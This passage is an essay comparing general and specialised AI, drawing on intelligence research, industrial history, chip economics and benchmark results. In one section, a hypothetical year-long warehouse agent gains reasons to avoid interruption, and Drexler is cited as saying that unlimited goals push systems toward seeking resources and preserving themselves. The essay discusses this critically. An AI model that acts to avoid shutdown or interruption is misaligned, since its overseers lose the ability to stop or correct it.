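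- The first score has variance *p*₁*Nv*, and the second has variance *p*₂*Nv*.
- The tests have about *p*₁*p*₂*N* modules in common, so their covariance is about *p*₁*p*₂*Nv*.
- The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances: *p*₁*p*₂*Nv* / √(*p*₁*Nv* × *p*₂*Nv*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂).

If a mind has 1,000 modules and each test uses a random 40% of them, any two tests share about 160 of their 400 modules. The correlation between their scores is 160/400, or 0.4. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the best single total accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10 = 46% of the variation. That is within the range psychologists find in real tests, although this imaginary mind has no general ability.

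Spearman's theory can produce exactly the same numbers. If *g* is the only thing two tests share, the correlation between them is the first test's correlation with *g* multiplied by the second's. If those are √*p*₁ and √*p*₂, the result is again √(*p*₁*p*₂), so we can't tell from the correlations alone which theory is right. *Measuring mental capacity*, a later paper on Thomson's model, calls the two theories "statistically indistinguishable" but says they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third theory, that abilities help one another to grow, as when a child who reads well finds it easier to learn history.

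Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's model amounts to Spearman's theory reached from a different starting point, and points out that Thomson never claimed it described how the mind physically works. The statistician Cosma Shalizi defends Thomson's argument but has also said that thousands of independent abilities are not a serious picture of thought. *g a statistical myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this and reasonably asks for a believable model that fits the data without anything resembling *g*. Until somebody supplies one, Thomson's argument defends Hanson against an objection but is not evidence that the modules exist.

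A mind made of separate specialists, each used for one kind of task, wouldn't produce these correlations unless something else, such as health or schooling, improved them all together. If modules are independent and each test uses a random 1% of them, the correlation between tests would be 0.01. To reach 0.4, the tests have to share many more modules. Each test could use a random 40% of all modules, or the same 50 core modules and 75 of its own, since 50/125 is 0.4. The second possibility resembles Ngo's suggestion that most tasks depend on the same few faculties.

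Even if Spearman was right, *g* describes only differences between people, so it can't reveal an ability that everyone has equally. Nor is it direct evidence about the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

### Experts on separate islands

People may do well on many tests and still have very narrow skills. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects evidence that human expertise rarely transfers from one subject to another. Radiologists, who search medical images for a living, are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a picture book. Surgeons' years of experience didn't predict their scores on a keyhole surgery simulator. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed randomly. Expert bridge players had more trouble than weaker players adapting to arbitrary rule changes.

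People also miss analogies between subjects. In experiments from 1980, participants had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When the researchers presented the story as part of a memory test, only 3 of 15 participants found the solution. In another experiment, where participants were given a hint to use the story, 76% found at least part of the solution.

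Kilov replies to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argue that real intelligence does "more with less" by applying a few deep ideas widely, as physicists use one inverse-square law for both gravity and electric charge. Kilov accepts that this happens but thinks it is rare, and that most experts look flexible because they have seen so many cases that few are new to them. Kilov therefore argues that if we call human experts intelligent, we should say the same of an "archipelago of experts", an AI made of millions of specialised modules with only weak links between them.

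The evidence about skills is convincing, but it concerns what people can do after years of practice in one field. The surgeon could have used the same brain to train as an accountant. Kilov also regards current language models as vast collections of specialised patterns, which means that one model can contain a whole set of separate skills. The argument is therefore about what deserves to be called intelligence, and it doesn't settle whether developers will build one system or many.

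### One body and one life

Human goals are less unified than human behaviour. In Minsky's book, a child has one agent that wants to build a tower and another that wants to knock it down. After split-brain surgery, a patient who has decided what to wear may find one hand reaching for something else. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that such patients complain of a disobedient limb but don't report a second personality. A body can walk in only one direction at a time, so even a divided mind has to settle most of its conflicts.

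Drexler explains the unity of the human mind by this kind of constraint. Evolution produced minds to guide organisms through life, and each organism had to survive, learn from its own experience and act on what it learned, all with one brain. He thinks people who expect a single superintelligent agent have unknowingly assumed that AI will share these features. Each is optional for software, but an agent that works for months on one job may acquire some of them.

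| Constraint on a person | A model that answers one request | An agent that works for months |
|---|---|---|
| One body, in one place | Absent: copies run in many places | Partly returns if the agent controls a single budget or machine |
| One continuous life | Absent: the job ends with the answer | Partly returns through memory, promises and unfinished plans |
| Learning and acting in the same brain | Absent: the parameters stay fixed | Partly returns through notes, and fully if the parameters keep changing |
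| Survival comes before everything else | Absent: nothing depends on continuing | Partly returns if shutdown would prevent the agent from finishing |

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse for a year. By the summer it has made agreements with suppliers, learned which deliveries tend to be late and begun to reorganise the shelves. A fresh copy of the same model without those records would be a poor replacement, so keeping this agent running has a practical value that it didn't have on the first day. The agent also has a reason to avoid interruptions, because they would disrupt its job. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that a system that persistently pursued an unlimited goal would tend to seek resources and preserve itself. But he denies that high ability requires such a goal, and the warehouse example supports his view, since the job has a budget and an end date. The operator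 can also save the agent's memory and restart it later, which nobody can do for a person.

Changes in how AI systems learn could make them more like human minds. In his 2019 report, Drexler calls it plausible that general learning ability requires human-like learning from human-like experience. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika want AI systems to keep learning from their work, as people do, instead of having their parameters frozen after training. If developers did this, learning and acting would no longer be separate, and each system would have its own history. A thousand copies that started with the same parameters would then become a thousand different specialists, unless the developer regularly merged what they had learned, as Patel imagines.

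## What the history of tools, machines and software shows

Hanson and Kelly both base part of their case on the fact that most tools are specialised. Some of the history fits their view very well. In other cases one general machine replaced dozens of specialised ones, and a few industries moved towards one kind and later towards the other.

### Machine tools

Machine tools, which cut and shape metal, became more specialised for more than a century. The economic historian Roderick Floud links this to the new industries of the late nineteenth century, such as bicycles, typewriters, sewing machines and cars, which all needed new equipment. John K. Brown found that builders of machine tools, locomotives and steam engines between 1850 and 1925 could have gained a lot by standardising their products, but their buyers had too much influence over the designs for them to do so.

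Ford's Highland Park plant, which made the Model T, took specialisation very far. The Henry Ford's *Ingersoll Milling Machine and Mass Production at Highland Park* (2020) describes a machine from 1912 that shaped the undersides of 15 engine blocks in one batch. According to The Henry Ford's *Foote-Burt Machine Boring Holes in Model T Motor Block*, another machine drilled 24 holes in each block from three directions as the last of 28 steps. Neither machine can have been much use for anything except Model T engines.

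Carlsson's *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective* (1983) follows the trend to the "Detroit automation" of the 1950s, when car makers linked rows of machines into continuous lines. These lines were so expensive and so hard to change that they were economical only for huge runs of identical parts. The trend had already begun to reverse in 1948, when an engineer began working out how to mill aircraft wings from solid slabs of aluminium. This work led to numerical control, in which a program guides the cutting tool, so a workshop can make a different part on the same machine by changing the program.

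The Italian gunmaker Beretta went through the whole cycle. Bohn (2005), in *From Art to Science in Manufacturing*, gives these figures from a study of the company:

| Year | New method at Beretta | Machines | Different products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | First machine tools | 3 | Unlimited |
| 1860 | Special-purpose machines and interchangeable parts | 50 | 3 |
| 1928 | Close supervision of standardised work | 150 | 10 |
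| 1950 | Statistical control of quality | 150 | 15 |
| 1976 | Numerical control | 50 | 100 |
| 1987 | Computer-integrated manufacturing | 30 | Unlimited |

Beretta's factory got its versatility from craftsmen in 1810 and from programmable machines in 1987. Beretta is only one company, and its industry had long since stopped leading manufacturing technology, but Carlsson describes the same reversal across metalworking.

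### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts along the length of every ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), all the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

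At first, owners used electricity only to replace the engine. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts at a textile mill in Connecticut. Other owners gave each department its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, for example, had 43 motors. Only later did most factories put a separate motor on each machine. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899 and 25% in 1909. The share rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929 (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*).

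Giving each machine its own motor often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as sharing motors, because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest work. But driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, and the indirect benefits of separate motors were much larger. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and move one machine without disturbing the others. According to a 1901 summary quoted by Devine, factories often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Developers might likewise divide work among many AI systems, even if this used more computing power, provided the arrangement made the work easier to change.

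However, while motors multiplied on the factory floor, power generation moved out of the factories and into large central stations. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* shows that the share of motor horsepower driven by bought electricity, rather than electricity made at the factory, rose from 37% in 1899 to 64% in 1929. Electrification is therefore a precedent for many small systems only if we count the motors and ignore the power stations.

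### Three-quarters of a million packages

Software is probably the best evidence for Hanson's claim that there are far more specific tools than general ones. Programmers publish ready-made pieces of code, called packages, in public registries where anyone can install them. PyPI, the registry for the programming language Python, grew from 311,063 packages in 2021 to 736,344 in March 2026, according to piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026). PyPI (2025) reported more than 130,000 new projects in 2025. In 2026 the registry has been adding nearly 900 a day, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), which over a year would be more than its total in 2021.

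The registry for JavaScript, the main language of web pages, is even larger. npm, which runs it, counted about 53,000 packages at the start of 2014 and 115,000 at the end of the year. *Open Source Package Ecosystem*, a personal web page, now gives a figure of more than 2 million.

These counts are a poor measure of value. In piwheels' data, 29% of Python packages have only ever had one version, and one package's name is the letter z repeated 188 times. Ecosyste.ms' *Critical Open Source Packages* separately lists the packages that make up 80% of downloads or of known uses, which suggests that use is uneven. But a package with a narrow function can still be used almost everywhere. One on that list, which creates and checks security tokens, has been downloaded 3 billion times. Hanson could fairly claim it as a specific tool of great value. But downloads aren't a good measure of value either,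 since Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) warns that automated and repeated downloads inflate the totals.

### The computer and the smartphone

The computer, which all these packages run on, is the strongest counterexample to a general trend towards specialised tools. Early electronic devices did one job each. Even ENIAC, an American computer of 1946 that could in theory do any calculation, mostly worked out tables for aiming artillery, and its operators had to rewire it by hand for a different problem. Later computers stored their instructions in memory, so operators could switch them to a new job by loading a new program instead of rewiring them.

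Thompson and Spanuth (2018) explain in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* why general-purpose chips beat specialised ones for decades. Every new use brought in more buyers, whose money paid for better chips, which made further uses possible. By one estimate, processors have become about 400,000 times as fast since 1971. A chip designed for a narrow purpose had far fewer buyers to pay for its development and soon fell behind.

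Smartphones had a similar effect on consumer electronics. A phone now does the work of a camera, music player, satellite navigator, voice recorder, alarm clock, torch and many other devices that people used to buy separately. Manufacturers shipped about 120 million digital cameras in 2010 and fewer than 10 million a year by the early 2020s. Most of the cameras still sold take much better pictures than a phone. Most buyers evidently preferred a fairly good camera that was always in their pocket. Kelly is therefore right that a Swiss army knife does nothing best, but wrong if he thinks this will stop it from replacing specialised tools.

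A few products also dominate operating systems and databases. Android and iOS run nearly all smartphones, and the same few database programs store records for banks, hospitals and online games.

### When a specialised chip pays

Since the mid-2000s, computing hardware has partly gone back to specialisation. A graphics processor, or GPU, runs at about a third of the speed of an ordinary processor but does roughly a hundred times as many calculations at once, which is useful for drawing images and training neural networks. In 2017 Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, estimated that GPUs made one deep-learning job more than 35 times as fast. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba were early to invest in specialised processors.

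Thompson and Spanuth's explanation is that general-purpose chips had stopped improving so quickly. They compare a specialised chip, whose speed stays at *P*ₛ, with a general one that starts at *P*ᵤ and improves at a rate *r* as its owner upgrades it. Suppose the specialised chip costs as much as *T* years of general chips and upgrades. It pays if it does more work over those years:

*P*ₛ*T* > *P*ᵤ(e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*

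If *T* is five years and general chips improve by 48% a year, as they did at their best, the specialised chip has to be at least 3.1 times as fast at the start. If they improve by 8% a year, as they did from 2008 to 2013, it needs to be only 1.2 times as fast.

The buyer also has to share the cost of designing the chip, which came to about $80 million for the most advanced kind in 2018. Thompson and Spanuth therefore calculated how many chips a designer would have to make before specialisation paid:

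| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | If general chips improve 48% a year | If general chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | About 83,000 | About 15,000 |
| 2 times | About 1,000,000 | About 81,000 |

Users also have to rewrite their software for specialised chips. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* reports an estimate of $11 per line of code, or $11 million for a million-line program. A company that has spent this much is unlikely to switch back. Scientists with rare or fast-changing calculations may never get a chip of their own, because there aren't enough of them to pay for it.

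The same reasoning should apply to AI models. While general-purpose models improve quickly, a specialised model has only a short time to earn back its cost before the next general one overtakes it. If progress slowed, specialised models would become a better investment. The thresholds would be much lower than for chips because adapting an existing model can cost far less than $80 million.

GPUs are an awkward example for either side. They are more specialised than ordinary processors, but the arithmetic they are good at is the same whether a neural network is learning chemistry or Greek. Researchers redesigned their methods to suit this more specialised hardware, and the result was language models, which are far more general than the programs they replaced.

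### Why programmers divide programs

Hanson expects AI to have many modules partly because good software does. David Parnas set out a reason for this, now well known to programmers, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example was a small program that makes an index. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line of text to the end until every word has been at the front, so "Tools and software" also becomes "and software tools" and "software tools and". It then sorts all the versions alphabetically.

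The obvious way to divide this program is by steps. One module reads the lines, another shifts the words, a third sorts the results, a fourth prints them, and a master module runs the others in order. But all the modules that handle the text depend on exactly how the computer stores it. If the text becomes too long to keep in memory and somebody has to store it differently, every module has to change.

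Parnas instead designed each module to hide one design decision from the others. One module stores the text, and the others can request only things like the third letter of the second word on line five. They don't depend on how the text is stored, so a programmer who changes the storage method has to change only that module. Different people can also start work sooner, because they need to agree only on the requests and not on the details of each table.

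Parnas pointed out that the two versions might be identical once the computer had assembled them into a working program. The divisions were for the people who had to write, change and understand the program. They could slow it down, because the modules would constantly call one another, so Parnas suggested that a tool merge them before the program ran. He supported the principle with an example and his own judgement rather than a controlled comparison, but programmers have widely accepted it.

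This weakens the inference from software to AI. If modules exist mainly because programmers can't keep a large system in their heads, then a system produced by training has less need of them. Modules still help when somebody has to inspect or repair the system. They might also help AI agents that write software together, since each agent can work with only a limited amount of text at a time.

Some companies have split large programs into smaller ones, while others have combined small programs into one. Netflix began to break up its main program after a corrupted database stopped it from shipping DVDs for three days in August 2008. By January 2016 it was running hundreds of small services on rented computers, so it no longer depended on a few large machines, any one of which could stop the whole system if it failed.

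In 2023 engineers at Amazon's Prime Video described a move the other way. Their tool for spotting faults in video streams, such as frozen pictures, had consisted of separate services that passed images to one another through shared storage, and it hit a limit at about 5% of the expected load. The engineers combined these services into one program that kept the images in memory, which cut the running cost by more than 90%. They kept much of the code and the overall design. The change affected only this tool, and Prime Video as a whole still consisted of many services.

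Hanson acknowledged on Overcoming Bias that the degree of integration in particular kinds of systems has changed many times in history, and wrote that such changes don't reveal "any huge global future integration trend". This is a good point, but it counts equally against a trend towards specialisation.

### General platforms and special uses

In many of these cases, something general supports many specialised uses. Central power stations supplied the same electricity to looms, lathes and printing presses. Computers run any program, and phones run well over a million apps. Specialised Python packages also cluster around a few general tools. In piwheels' data, more than 20,000 packages have names beginning with "odoo", a system for running a business, and 16,046 begin with "django-", after a toolkit for building websites.

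Economists call technologies such as electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies. David and Wright quote a description of them as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions". Specialised products can also draw on a lot of shared knowledge that is easy to miss. *Technological change in ICT* (Bresnahan, 2019) applies an older account of machine tools to information technology. In that account, toolmakers built up a common pool of knowledge by serving many different industries. Sewing-machine and bicycle factories, for example, needed different machines, but both needed someone who knew how to cut metal accurately.

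This pattern is easy to see everywhere because anyone can choose where to draw the line between the layers. David and Wright complain that lists of general-purpose technologies have become so long that the concept "may be getting out of hand". The steam engine was also a platform, since it drove every machine in the building. The pattern therefore existed before and after electrification, and a factory owner couldn't have used it to predict which arrangement would win. It also doesn't help predict how much the platform will do by itself, since the electricity company left the looms to others while phone makers built the camera into the phone.

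So far, AI models mostly resemble platforms, because companies use one model for many purposes, and they have added to the number of specialised tools instead of replacing them. The word "mcp", from a standard for connecting AI models to other software, appears in the names of 13,420 Python packages, more than the word "python" does. OpenSSF also reports that AI is speeding up the production of open-source packages.

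Unlike earlier platforms, a model can do some of the specialised work itself. A power station can't design a loom, and a computer of 1960 could do nothing until somebody wrote a program for it. A model can often calculate a user's tax directly or write a tax program on the spot. If it writes the program, that adds one more specialised tool, but the tool may exist for ten minutes and have one user. Measured by breadth, nearly all the ability would then be in the model, but a count of the tools would suggest that most of it was in specialised programs.

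A company might still prefer a fixed program that an accountant has checked, because it is cheap to run and gives the same answer every time. This is a good reason to expect many specialised tools to survive, but a weaker reason to expect the intelligence that makes and chooses them to be divided among many systems too.

### A forecast from 1940

Hanson's rule is to expect AI to develop like ordinary software unless there is a specific reason not to. We can test this rule by imagining a forecaster in 1940 predicting the future of calculating machines from the history of tools.

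Stored-program computers began to reverse a trend that would have led forecasters to expect a better machine for each kind of calculation. Metalworking had been moving toward specialised machines for over a century, and calculation seemed to be following it. Shops had cash registers, engineers had slide rules, offices sorted punched cards, and separate machines predicted tides and aimed guns. Within about ten years, stored-program computers had begun to make most of these machines unnecessary. Numerical control then started to reverse the trend in machine tools as well, although Carlsson notes that mass-production methods kept improving into the early 1970s.

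In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing had shown that a single machine could carry out any calculation that any other such machine could, given the right instructions. A forecaster who knew this would have had reason to set the history of tools aside. But Turing had proved only that a general machine was possible, not that it would be cheap enough to replace the others. So Hanson's rule, with its exception, might have given the right answer in 1940, but only to someone who recognised the importance of Turing's very abstract paper.

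Hanson could also reply, correctly, that the specialised machines came back as programs, and cite the 736,344 Python packages as evidence. But this changes what the forecast implies about one system or many. In 1940 a person who wanted to predict tides and add up a payroll needed two machines. By 1960 the owner of one machine could do both.

A forecast depends heavily on which examples the forecaster chooses. Someone who had studied electric motors instead of drilling machines would have seen one general device spreading into every industry, and might well have predicted a general calculator. Forecasts about AI have the same problem. Language models are software, which suggests many modules, but they are also products of learning, like human brains, and general machines that run on instructions, like computers. Each comparison has some merit, and each suggests a different result.

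The difficulty of switching between tasks may be a better guide. Ford's drilling machine could do only one job because changing it meant rebuilding it. Numerical control and stored programs made switching easy, and in both cases general machines took over work that specialised ones had done. Specialised machines, such as AI chips, have done well where switching is still difficult or where one job is so large that nobody wants to switch. A language model switches easily, since it needs only a few words of instruction to go from tax law to poetry. This explanation was fitted to a few cases after the fact, but it can still guide what to look for.

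Some of the economic lessons should carry over to AI however people build it. Running a very large model for a trivial job wastes money, just as turning every shaft in a factory to power one lathe did. A narrow system still has to serve enough users to cover its development costs. People repairing a system will want to know where one part ends and the next begins.

This history can't show what happens when a system learns, because the tools in it didn't learn. A motor that had driven looms for ten years was no better at driving a lathe, so a factory lost nothing by giving each machine its own motor. A model that learns chemistry may also get better at medicine, and separate models for the two subjects would lose that benefit. Or learning one subject may make the model worse at the other, because both rely on the same limited set of parameters, and then two smaller models would do better.

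## Does one general model beat many specialised ones?

Training a model on one subject can improve its performance on another, which researchers call transfer, or worsen it, which they call negative transfer. The choice between one model and many depends on which effect is larger for the work involved. In several well-documented comparisons since 2023, a general-purpose model matched or outperformed systems built specifically for the task. Specialised models have stayed most competitive where the task is narrow and examples are plentiful, or where a low price matters more than extra ability.

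### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that, in the long run, general methods that can use more computing power beat methods built on expert knowledge. Researchers usually start by building their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, but then progress levels off. As computing gets cheaper, a simpler program that relies on search or learning overtakes it.

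In the 1970s, some entrants in a US government speech recognition competition used what they knew about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using statistical methods, which relied on less knowledge and far more calculation. In 1997 a chess machine beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of moves. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Much the same happened in Go twenty years later.

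Sutton's lesson is about methods, not models. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, used a very general method but could only play chess. A company could train a hundred narrow systems with one learning method without contradicting Sutton. His history weakens the part of Hanson's case that draws on hand-written programs, but it doesn't show that a single model should have all the skills.

### Finance and medicine in 2023

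In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced its own language model, with 50 billion parameters. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) describe in *BloombergGPT* how they combined 363 billion tokens of financial text (a token is a word or part of one) with 345 billion tokens of general text. Bloomberg's wide variety of tasks favoured a general model, but most of the tasks were financial, and earlier specialised models had convinced the team that "general models cannot replace them".

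OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested it on financial tasks without extra training. The paper compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT and with small models that other researchers had trained for one task each.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
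| Judging the mood of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the mood of news and social media posts | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering questions that need calculations | 43 | 76 | 61 |

The last row shows the percentage of correct answers. The other rows show F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

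GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on everything except finding names. Even there, an older general model, GPT-NeoX, did as well as BloombergGPT, so the financial training doesn't seem to explain the result. The small models did much better, clearly winning two of the five tasks and coming close on two more. But the one that found names depended heavily on its training examples, scoring 83 after training on agreements like those in the test and only 17 after training on general text.

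Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done better because it was larger. If so, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of generality and size. In practice, general models tend to be larger because they have more buyers, whose money pays for more training. Sales of general-purpose chips once paid for their development in the same way.

The medical contest was closer. Google's Med-PaLM 2 was a general model, PaLM 2, with further training on medical questions. Mahdavi (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, gives its best score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, as 86.5%. GPT-4 got 81.4% when researchers showed it five examples and asked for an answer. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, a study from Microsoft, raised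 this to 90.2% without changing the model. Their method, Medprompt, works like this:

1. GPT-4 answers a stock of practice questions and explains its reasoning. The program keeps only the explanations that led to the right answer.
2. For each new question, the program finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with their explanations.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

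With a prompting method called Medprompt, GPT-4 beat or equalled the medically trained Med-PaLM 2 on all nine medical tests in the study. Without it, GPT-4 was behind on seven, level on one and ahead by a tenth of a point on the other. So medical training helped, but clever prompting helped more. Med-PaLM 2 also had an elaborate prompting scheme, which could call the model 44 times for one question.

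GPT-4 scored 83.8% with example explanations written by clinicians and 86.9% with ones it wrote itself, which fits the bitter lesson. Medprompt worked about as well in subjects such as law and accounting as in medicine. But these were multiple-choice exams, and Nori and colleagues warn that success on them doesn't show that a model would be useful in a hospital.

Both approaches started with a broad model. One adapted it by changing its parameters and the other by changing its prompt, so neither produced a specialist in Drexler's original sense.

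### From silver medal to full marks

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind tried a specialised approach to the problems one year and a general one the next.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It had trained on millions of problems, and each proof it found became training material for harder ones. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. Its language model proposed new points and lines, and a separate program worked out what followed from them. People had to translate the problems into formal language first. One solution took minutes and others up to three days, while student contestants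 had two sessions of four and a half hours. Together the systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

A year later the company used a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model, in a mode called Deep Think that explores several lines of reasoning at once. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report a score of 35 in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI's entry, which the company described as a general reasoning system, also scored 35.

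| Year | System | Approach | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Two specialised systems, formal language | 28 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General model with extra mathematical training | 35 |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model | General reasoning model | 35 |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | Language model | 42 |

Luong and Lockhart mention that Gemini had extra training on mathematical proofs, a collection of good solutions and some tips on olympiad problems. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports a score of only 31.5% for the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also quotes a Google DeepMind researcher as saying that Deep Think could reach the same 35 points without the olympiad material. The general approach worked, but it needed a lot of training in reasoning and plenty of time to think.

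This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the problems were different and a year of progress separated the attempts. The 2024 systems also weren't purely specialised, since a version of Gemini had translated the practice problems for AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2's language model was based on Gemini.

In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get full marks at the maths Olympiad, according to Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). The Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that Huawei also announced a perfect score, and that only 7 of the 666 human contestants got one. An American investor then gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math, and reported that all four scored the full 42 points. Axiom Math specialises in mathematics, so a specialist did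 as well as the generalists, but the test can't show which is better when they all get full marks.

General models now also do the kind of work AlphaProof was built for. The thousand copies of Claude Fable 5.2 that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem were writing a proof for a computer to check, a task that in 2024 seemed to need a dedicated system.

### One number for many tests

In late 2026, a few general-purpose models lead most fields that testers measure. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index and are also among the strongest models in mathematics and programming.

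Epoch AI built the index because single tests don't last. A test that separates this year's models will be too easy next year, and scores on different tests aren't comparable. The solution comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model has an ability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose that *a* is 0.1 for two tests, with difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with an ability of 150 should get 73% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one. A model with an ability of 170 should get 95% and 73%. In practice, only the scores are known at first, so a program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as the sets of tests they took overlap enough to link them.

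The method works well only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If they do, their scores have a common factor, much like Spearman's *g* in people. This helps buyers, because the best general model for legal work will probably be close to the best for chemistry.

But a common factor reveals little about what is inside the models. A developer with more money can buy more computing power, data and staff, which raise scores on all the tests. Scores would rise together even if each model were a bundle of unrelated skills, as Thomson showed for human tests. The factor also doesn't show that general models beat specialists, because the comparison includes few specialists. A chess program would get full marks for chess and nothing for law, so no single number could describe its abilities.

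### How a general model becomes a specialist

Developers can specialise a general model in several ways without training a new one from scratch. One way is fine-tuning, in which they continue the model's training on examples from one field, changing its parameters slightly. Developers used fine-tuning to make Med-PaLM 2.

Low-rank adaptation is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. One layer of a network might have a table of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, or nearly 17 million. The developer adds the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 × 8 and the other 8 × 4,096. Together these have only 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% of the original number. A company could keep one large model and a hundred such corrections, one for each department. If each distinct set of parameters counts as a model, the company would have a hundred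 models, but they would share nearly all their parameters.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to match a large model's answers to a great many questions. The large model is called the teacher. If all the questions concern insurance claims, the student may come close to the teacher on claims but be very poor at poetry. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, sees two paths for language models, one towards ever larger models and the other towards small ones that developers distil for particular fields.

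Mixture-of-experts puts the specialisation inside a single model. The developer replaces some of the network's large blocks with many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router that chooses a few of them for each token. For example, a model with 4 billion shared parameters and 64 experts of 1 billion each would hold 68 billion parameters. If the router chose two experts per token, the model would use only 6 billion parameters for each one, so it could store a great deal while needing relatively little computation.

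As in the translation network that Drexler cited, the specialities emerge during training. An expert may end up handling punctuation or a certain kind of verb rather than an academic subject. The experts are still parts of one general model with one set of parameters, so developers can use specialisation where it helps without building separate systems.

### The case for specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, accept the bitter lesson but still expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. They argue that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still do better if it works on nothing else.

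Protein folding is the best example in favour of specialised models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind described in 2021, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Its designers tailored the network and its training to that one task, and it was far more accurate than any earlier method. Researchers still build dedicated models for such work. The task suits them because decades of laboratory measurements provide training examples, the answer is a set of positions in space rather than text, and researchers can check predictions against measured shapes. A general model can run AlphaFold as a tool, but AlphaFold still makes the prediction.

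The group's theoretical argument is weaker. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other on average over every possible problem. Nearly all of those problems are noise that nobody wants to solve. Useful tasks have a lot in common, and the theorem doesn't rule out one model that does well on all of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, correctly, that a fixed budget achieves more per task when it covers fewer tasks, but budgets aren't fixed. GPT-4 could be worse value per task than a specialised finance model and still beat it, because OpenAI had spent so much more in total.

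They argue that even people are not general. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. They answer that real people have little of any of these. Both points are fair, but they concern all possible tasks, while a company choosing between one model and ten cares only about the tasks it has.

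Another argument is that errors accumulate over long jobs. If a language model makes an error with probability *e* at each step, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With one error in a thousand steps, a job of 10,000 steps would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. This assumes that any error is fatal and goes unnoticed. In practice, agents can test and correct their work, and jobs as long as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem have succeeded.

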